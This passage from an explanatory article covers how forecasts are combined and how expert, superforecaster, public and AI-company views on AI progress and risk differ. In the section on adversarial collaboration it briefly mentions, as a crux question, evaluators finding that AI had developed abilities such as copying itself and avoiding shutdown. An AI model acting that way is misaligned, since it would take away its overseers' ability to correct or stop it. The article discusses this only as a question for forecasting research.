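Among the entries with enough settled questions to analyze, 77 had forecasts that correlated above 0.95 with the market price. Dominus notes that this does not prove they copied the price, since a good forecaster working alone might reach similar numbers. But if ten systems do copy a price of 70%, their agreement adds no information beyond the price. Copying a well-informed market is a sensible way for one forecaster to be accurate, but it makes a panel of forecasters less informative.

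### When agreement supports a more extreme forecast

Agreement between people with different evidence can justify more confidence than any of them has alone. Suppose five forecasters each start at 50% and move to 70% after seeing some evidence. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, from 1:1 to 7:3. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. If all five saw the same evidence, the probability is still 70%.

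Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give a similar example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so the probability that they picked that coin is 2/3. If two forecasters watched the same flip, each should say 2/3, and their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin and each saw heads, each should still say 2/3, but the combined odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. Someone who sees only the two forecasts therefore can't tell whether the combined forecast should be 2/3 or 4/5.

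Most panels fall between these extremes. If the errors in *n* forecasters' evidence follow a bell curve and have correlation *r*, the combined log odds are the average log odds multiplied by *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). This multiplier is the effective number of independent forecasters, and its formula is the same one used earlier for correlated questions. The table shows the combined probability from five forecasts of 70%.

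| Correlation between errors in the evidence | Effective number of forecasters | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Even a modest overlap in their evidence removes much of the gain from agreement. At a correlation of 0.2, the chance that the five are wrong is about 9%, six times what it would be if their evidence were independent.

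The starting probability matters as much as the overlap. If two people start at 10% and each moves to 30% on independent evidence, combining their evidence gives about 62%. If they both start at 70% and stay there, they have found no evidence to shift the estimate, and their agreement gives no one else a reason to change theirs.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability directly away from the prior, the probability forecasters started with. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* gives this more precise description because many methods simply move the pool toward the nearer of 0% and 100%. That is the right direction when the prior is 50%, but if the prior is 10% and the forecasts are 30%, it lowers the pool when extremizing should raise it.

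Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

new probability = *pᵃ* ÷ (*pᵃ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵃ*)

This multiplies the log odds by *a*. If *a* is 1, nothing changes, while an exponent of 2.5 turns 70% into 89%.

The first reason for extremizing, or moving a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%, is the limits of the probability scale, which also contribute to the hard-easy effect. Random errors near either limit pull the average toward 50%. Using the median avoids this problem. The second reason applies to the median as well. People who know that they lack some of the evidence sensibly make less extreme forecasts. Each may be well calibrated, but a group whose members hold different pieces of evidence knows more than any of them, so its pooled forecast should be more extreme.

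Baron and colleagues tried this on forecasts from the first year of the geopolitical tournament that Moore and colleagues later analyzed. For each question, they split forecasters by self-rated expertise, then found the exponent that gave the best Brier score.

| Pooled forecast | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
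| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The mean needs more extremizing than the median, and the forecasts of the experts, who presumably think they are missing less evidence, need less than those of the others.

The gains are probably overstated, however. Baron and colleagues scored each exponent on the same questions they had used to choose it. They also left out two questions, one because it was a near miss and the other because they considered it misleading. In the second, the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, which is when extremizing does the most damage. They present the results as an illustration, not as a test.

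*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) provides stronger support. Its method outperformed several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give a theoretical explanation for why extremizing often works. In their model of calibrated forecasters, the most likely amount of extremizing needed grows with the diversity of the forecasters' information. They also point out that people usually choose the amount by fitting it to past outcomes, which is impossible for a single event whose outcome is still unknown.

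This makes exponents from geopolitics a weak guide to AI. If AI forecasters share more of their evidence, an exponent of 2.5 would turn a well-founded 70% into an overconfident 89%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, also includes the extra parameter among its reasons for skepticism. Extremizing made the errors worse on Metaculus's AI questions about quantities and dates where the community was already overconfident.

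### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

An earlier example combined a forecaster who always knows the outcome with one who always says 50%. Both were calibrated, but their average was underconfident. Averaging calibrated forecasts makes them uncalibrated in other cases too. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, summarize the result from Hora (2004), *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, that any weighted average of two different calibrated distributions is uncalibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) gives the corresponding result for the probabilities of events, with two or more forecasters.

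For two forecasters and an event, the proof is short. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their forecasts, with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂ across many questions, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. For the average of the two forecasts:

covariance with the outcome = ½(*V*₁ + *V*₂)

variance = ½(*V*₁ + *V*₂) − ¼ × variance of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

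The covariance is larger than the variance whenever the forecasts differ. The covariance divided by the variance is the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a reliability diagram, so the slope is greater than 1. The line is therefore steeper than the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two forecasters each see a different flip of it. A forecaster who sees heads gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed, and one who sees tails gives 0, because only the fair coin can land tails. When both see heads, their average forecast is 67%, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When one sees heads and the other sees tails, their average is 33%, but the coin is never two-headed. Regressing the outcome on the average forecast gives a slope of 1.5.

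The proof also shows how the correction depends on disagreement. If two calibrated forecasters give the same probability on every question, the slope is exactly 1 and their average needs no extremizing. If they often differ, they must be using different evidence, and their average is underconfident. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes the same tendency in forecasts of quantities, where the pool becomes more underconfident as forecasters' means spread apart. The paper proposes leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting instead adjust the average with a flexible curve. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, this adjustment can work even when the individual forecasts are uncalibrated.

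These theorems apply to calibrated forecasters, but many real forecasters are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan show that averaging tends to widen distributions, which helps explain why it works well when individual forecasts are too narrow. A panel of overconfident people can therefore produce a well-calibrated average, and extremizing that average would make it overconfident.

### What Aumann's agreement theorem shows

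In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event if they start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Under these conditions, if their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

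The theorem does not guarantee that the number they agree on is correct, or that it reflects everything they know between them. Suppose Ann and Bob each secretly flip a fair coin and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Each says 50%, whichever side their own coin shows. They agree at once, and repeating their numbers would teach them nothing more, but if they showed each other their coins, they would know whether the coins match.

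In the basket example, exchanging numbers is enough. A forecaster who hears the other say "2/3" learns that the other flip was also heads, and both then move to 4/5. Ann's number, by contrast, is the same whatever she saw, so nobody can infer her evidence from it. Forecasters who exchange reasons as well as probabilities are less likely to have this problem.

The theorem also doesn't justify splitting the difference with everyone who disagrees. People who forecast AI often start with different views about which past technologies are relevant, so they lack the common prior the theorem requires. Their disagreement can persist even if each of them reasons well. If they settle on one number only to avoid conflict, the theorem gives no reason to trust it.

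### Learning from another person's probability

Suppose a doctor is 97% sure that a dose is safe, and an equally competent colleague, who checked separately, is 96% sure. The second opinion seems to support the first. Yet when philosophers have asked what a person should do on learning only someone else's probability, one common answer is to move toward it. Averaging the two probabilities, which is one way to do that, would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%.

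Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn, Hitchcock and Velasco defend a different rule in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016). If one person's probability is *p* and the other's is *q*, the new probability is:

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

The doctor's probability rises to 99.9%, higher than either person's original figure. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and argue that a good rule should allow it. Even a colleague who was 60% sure would raise the doctor's figure to about 98%, whereas averaging would cut it to 78.5%.

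This rule multiplies the odds, as in the case of five independent forecasters, so it also gives the right answer when the two people have different evidence and 50% is the neutral starting point. If both doctors relied on the same faulty chart, 99.9% would be far too confident. Synergy shows that agreement can justify more confidence, but how much depends on the evidence behind the two numbers.

### When a minority knows better

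Counting votes or averaging probabilities fails when most people share the same mistake, as they did on Koriat's misleading questions. To correct for this, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) to ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning it gets more votes than people predicted.

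Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes because it is the state's best-known city. They expect nearly everyone to agree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect many people to get it wrong and say yes. If the average prediction is that 80% will say yes, the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because it gets 35% of the votes instead of the expected 20%.

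Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

Forecasts are harder, because often nobody knows the answer yet. The method might still help if a minority had better evidence, such as employees of AI companies who have used unreleased models. They would expect to be outnumbered because they would know that outsiders had not seen those models.

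But a mistaken minority can also know that it is outnumbered. Suppose 20% of a panel believes a false theory and correctly expects 20% support for it, while everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction is 8%, which is below the actual 20%, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. The method does not distinguish special knowledge from an unusual belief, so a surprisingly popular AI forecast is a reason to ask its supporters for their evidence.

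### Agreement among AI forecasters

Asking one AI model the same question many times can produce strong agreement but very little new evidence. If ten copies of a model each give an event a 70% chance, treating their forecasts as independent would imply a 99.98% chance. But the copies had the same training, and if they also read the same articles, their combined forecast should stay close to 70%. Averaging repeated answers reduces the randomness in individual answers, but it doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time.

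*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether AI models benefit from seeing one another's forecasts. The study used 202 settled yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each group had three members, which were either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 or three copies of the same model. The members first made separate forecasts, then read the group's forecasts and reasons and forecast again. In some groups every member received the same background information, and in others each received a different part. The table shows the logarithmic score of each group's median forecast, where lower is better.

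| Group | Background information | Before exchange | After exchange | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical models | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Identical models | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4%, while the identical groups did not improve. The shared-error model predicts this, since a copy is unlikely to detect a mistake it would have made itself. But the evidence is weak, because only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for running four tests. The exchange also had no clear effect on calibration.

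Schneider and Schramm did not find that groups gained most when each member held different information, although they had expected this because the exchange would pool that information. The background information also did not significantly improve the models' separate forecasts, so the experiment could not show whether models can pool useful evidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a larger study of exam questions rather than forecasts, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate course had collected from AI models. The students collected 50 answers at a time to each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from a mathematics competition.

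Agreement was a weak guide to correctness. More consistent answers were right more often in every comparison, but the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but not more accurate. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of them.

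Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. In a smaller test of 48 questions, shuffling the options reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, but the size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions. The students also wrote their own prompts, and *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, finds signs that differences between prompts affected some results. The models are older than today's best, so the error rates may not apply to newer ones.

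Using models from different companies reduces shared error but does not eliminate it. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of them wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 also shared more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than expected by chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. All four models were wrong on six questions. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make correct models appear to share an error. Otherwise, the likely causes include overlapping training data and common misconceptions, which could also affect forecasts. Four models from two companies may therefore provide much less evidence than four independent forecasts would.

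## How do agreement and confidence vary between communities?

Two groups can have different median forecasts even though most of their members' forecasts overlap. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert predicts that AI-discovered drugs will account for 25% of U.S. sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the median member of the public predicts 15%. But a quarter of the experts say 10% or less and another quarter say 50% or more, so the experts differ from one another far more than the typical expert differs from the typical member of the public. Comparing groups therefore requires looking at how much the members agree and how sure each one is, as well as the gap between medians.

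### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Murphy and colleagues recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between these groups on questions about the pace of AI progress, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the common idea that economists doubt AI while people in the industry expect rapid progress. The tests could have missed modest differences, because with groups of about 70 people whose members disagree widely, they can detect only large ones. Only 20 of the industry experts work at one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to show whether staff there have unusual views.

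Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases. The superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%, and was indistinguishable in only 9%. Part of this contrast comes from sample size, since a test can detect smaller differences with 1,400 members of the public than with 60 superforecasters. A randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance.

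The order of the groups also changes from question to question. The table combines results from the panel's first surveys with later ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its 2026 timelines update. In the last two rows, the median forecaster in each group gives the event a 50% chance of happening by the year shown.

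| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of U.S. ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Worldwide capacity of very large data centers, 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Three companies with at most five employees are worth $10 billion each | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

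Only the data center forecasts follow the expected order, with experts highest, superforecasters next and the public lowest. No group is consistently the most cautious in these results, which may not be typical because the organizers picked them as highlights.

The experts are closest to being both divided and unsure, since disagreement and individual uncertainty each account for about half of the variance in their forecasts. Disagreement accounts for a larger share among the public. Superforecasters also disagree with one another. When the panel forecast the best score an AI would get on a hard programming test in 2030, a quarter of the superforecasters said 60% or more, while the median expert said 33%.

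Forecasters can also give similar numbers for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed high company valuations and rapid data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without requiring more staff. Their forecasts may match today, but a fall in AI companies' revenue would affect them very differently.

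Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together in their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. The panel rated this impact on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, halving the gap between them. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts also agreed more on the most likely level, with the share choosing level 8 rising from 38% to 53%, but on average they still gave that level only a 35% chance.

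### Leaders of AI companies

In their best-known predictions, AI company leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said there was about a 100% chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030.

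These leaders agree that very capable AI is close, but their dates span almost a decade and they are not all describing the same milestone. Only Musk gave a number for his confidence, and taken at face value it expresses complete certainty, while Hassabis allowed for a wide range. The panel's organizers chose these quotations to illustrate aggressive predictions, so we can't infer from them how much company leaders agree in general.

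Some of the apparent conflict with the experts comes from comparing different kinds of statement. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. But "could" does not give a probability, and an expert who expects slight growth may still see some chance of mass unemployment. The organizers also contrasted the leaders' views with the panel's average answer of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this figure is a predicted vote share, not a probability.

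### When the panel expects AGI

The panel's forecasts of AGI allow a better comparison. In April and May 2026 the panel answered the two-part question described earlier, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in June. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the superforecasters expected it slightly sooner, with a median year of 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

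The institute also reported that experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives this century. If these are medians of the experts' own percentiles, like the panel's other published ranges, a typical expert's range is 26 years wide, much wider than the three-year gap between experts and superforecasters. The institute's summary doesn't give the spread of the experts' central years, so it shows that they are unsure but not whether they agree.

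Without the condition, the medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is still decades later than most company leaders predict.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. The review rates none of the groups as especially reliable.

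### The division over existential risk

The widest gaps between groups concern whether AI will cause human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of this happening by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade one another, but their forecasts barely converged.

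Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, would say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance of this happening by 2100, and AI experts gave 87%, although only five experts answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts and debated. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

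The skeptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that the world economy or population would stay tiny for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, so the gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Events outside the debate caused some of the change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

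Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and do the most to change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if the answer were yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it were no. For a pair of participants 22.7 points apart, the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only 1.2 points. The institute notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find any single question that would bring them together, because if there were one, they would probably disagree less already.

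### How two united camps make a divided field

Suppose five people expect between 3% and 7% of ride-hailing trips to be driverless in 2030, and five others expect between 68% and 72%. Each person's range is four points wide. All ten people are confident and agree with the others in their camp, but when the camps are combined, disagreement accounts for about 99% of the variance in their forecasts. The combined median is 37.5%, far outside everyone's range. If the survey had recruited one more person from the lower camp, the median would have dropped to about 7%.

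People in either camp who talk mostly to each other will hear almost no dissent, so each camp may feel that the question is nearly settled even though the field as a whole is deeply split. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that people would mainly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, although social pressure could also influence them.

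The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group puts it at 20%. Both groups therefore consider a catastrophe unlikely, but the skeptics are much more confident that humanity will avoid one.

How closely the skeptics agree depends on whether their forecasts are compared in percentage points or in odds. One skeptic described a 1% risk as high, which is less than a percentage point above the group's median of 0.12% but about eight times as high in odds. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of about 200 in odds, so the skeptics are still close to one another compared with their distance from the concerned group. But for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, the difference between 0.12% and 1% could matter a great deal. The concerned group also disagreed among themselves about which dangers were most likely and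 how likely they were.

Many participants in both groups said they were not claiming to predict distant events with confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the skeptics' forecast of 0.12%. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group's reasoning is sound, and that if it is, the risk is 20%. This possibility alone adds 1 percentage point to the skeptic's forecast. To stay at 0.12%, the skeptic must think there is at most a 0.6% chance that this reasoning is sound. A skeptic could reply that even if the reasoning is partly right, the risk would be far below 20%.

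### Agreement about the next thousand years

The same two groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider set of harms. The median chance that AI will cause at least one of several severe outcomes within a thousand years was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Both medians are fairly near 50%, so the typical member of each group was unsure, and the two groups together come close to the agreed-and-unsure combination.

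Both groups were also fairly confident that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The longer time span explains only part of the difference between the skeptics' short-run and long-run forecasts. If their 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is still about 19 times their forecast of existential catastrophe. The rest must come from the wider range of harms in the long-run forecast or from a belief that most of the danger lies after 2100.

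### AI researchers' estimates of extinction

A survey of a whole profession tends to show less polarized views than a project that recruits two opposing sides. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, using three wordings of the question for different groups of researchers.

| Cause in the question | Median | Average | Width of the middle half of answers |
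|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

The averages are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

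The answers also depended on wording. People asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The first is one form of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less sensitive to wording, but some of the apparent spread in their views could still come from unstable answers.

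A typical researcher gives AI-caused extinction a 5% chance, and so is fairly sure it will not happen. Researchers were divided and less sure about AI's overall effect on humanity. When they split 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

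Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. Only 10% of those asked said their view of when machines will outperform people at every task differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's, while 44% said "not much".

### Anthropic's staff and U.S. adults

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, compared the views of its staff with those of U.S. adults. The staff who responded showed strong agreement on a fast forecast, with 91% expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of U.S. workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

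These percentages measure agreement, not confidence. The staff agree, but a staff member who thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60% likely could have given the same answer as one who was 99% sure. The U.S. adults are divided, and the larger share don't expect such a discovery.

The two surveys also differed in ways that affect the comparison. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, reports that 1,334 staff from all departments answered an internal poll and 10,980 adults answered through an online panel. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Adults did have that option, and between 12% and 21% chose it, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers. If that range applies to the question about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the share of adults who expected one falls from 39% to about 31–34% when "don't know" answers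 are included. When the pollsters asked a new sample of adults in September, the 39% figure had risen to 44%.

The researchers also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which implied U.S. growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median adult and 17.1% for the median staff member. These rates are not direct forecasts, and they depend on the choice of model. Even the adults' rate is about twice the 2.5% that economists predicted when Karger and colleagues asked them about growth directly.

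### Why the groups differ

The staff and the adults largely agreed about what AI can do now, which weakens the obvious explanation that the staff's view comes from better information, gained by building and using the newest systems. They differed more in how useful they had found AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of adults said that it cuts the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less. People who have seen large savings may reasonably expect further savings, although staff jobs may also be unusually easy to speed up.

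In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that this link was about equally strong in each. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about AI and not about the labor market. Karger and colleagues found the opposite pattern of disagreement among economists forecasting growth. Both results can hold because they concern different people and questions.

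Missing information is a poor explanation for the division over existential risk. After weeks of discussion, participants in the adversarial collaboration could summarize each other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that short readings barely changed AI experts' beliefs either. In that survey, people who wanted to build more powerful AI as fast as possible also held different technical beliefs from people who never wanted to build AGI. However, some information may be hard to convey in an argument. The skeptics were usually unmoved by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds.

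Selection certainly contributes to the differences between communities. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its two groups because they disagreed, and found the concerned participants through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, which has long taken risks from AI seriously. The 20-point gap therefore measures disagreement between those two groups, not among experts in general. Anthropic's staff also chose to join a company founded on the expectation that AI will become very powerful. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

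The effect of incentives is harder to test. A company leader who predicts rapid progress may attract investors and recruits, while the panel rewards its members for accuracy. Anthropic staff's answers to an internal poll suggest that many of them also expect rapid progress, so company leaders' predictions are probably not only salesmanship. But staff also have a stake in the company's success, which could influence what they sincerely believe. Rewards for accuracy give forecasters little incentive to be accurate about human extinction, since nobody could collect a reward for having predicted it.

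Different forecasting habits explain more of the division over extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted. These habits matter most when forecasters have no track record to consult. That would explain why superforecasters agree with experts on most of the panel's questions about the next few years but disagree with many experts about extinction.

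*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after anonymous feedback. They disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power. Some of their disagreement was about values, which more evidence about AI would not settle. For example, experts who agree on how a harm would happen may still disagree about which companies should be responsible for it.

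### Do groups that agree also feel more sure?

No study appears to have measured whether groups of AI forecasters who agree more are also more confident, or whether confidence and agreement rise together across questions about AI. Koriat found that they do rise together across general-knowledge questions.

The closest work concerns individual experts rather than communities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tests whether each expert gave wider uncertainty ranges on the questions where their estimates were further from the group's consensus. Some did, while others may have been systematically overconfident or underconfident. The test treats distance from the consensus as a reason for doubt, which is sensible only if the consensus is usually right. An expert who knows something the others have missed could justifiably give a narrow range far from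 everyone else's.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects the data needed to compare groups. For each question and group, researchers could compare the spread of central forecasts with the width of a typical member's range. They would have to allow for how far ahead each forecast is, because both measures tend to be larger for later dates. Otherwise they might find a strong correlation that only reflected the difference between forecasts for next year and forecasts for 2040. On yes-or-no questions, agreement and confidence are also linked by arithmetic. If everyone gives a probability below 1%, they are all confident and their forecasts can't be more than one percentage point apart.

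Existing results suggest that agreement within a community is at most loosely related to its members' confidence. For example, Karger and colleagues' AI experts were about as unsure as their superforecasters about labor force participation in 2050, but disagreed with each other twice as much.

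## How have widely shared AI forecasts turned out?

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the institute's announcement of its accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

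The Forecasting Research Institute also published the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks: MATH (math competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

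| AI measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmark questions, forecasters predicted the best score by June 2025. Any exact score is very unlikely, so the percentages must be the chance of a range of scores, presumably the score AI reached or higher. For the Olympiad question, they predicted the year AI would win gold, so the percentages are presumably the chance of gold by 2025.

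On that reading, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50% over many questions, because half of all outcomes would land in the upper half of the forecast. Of the three benchmark outcomes, one fell inside the middle half of the experts' forecast, one at the upper edge of that range and one just above it. The experts' central forecasts were too low, but their ranges were about wide enough. Two of the three outcomes fell in the top tenth of the superforecasters' forecast. The superforecasters had lower central forecasts than the experts and also left too little room for fast progress.

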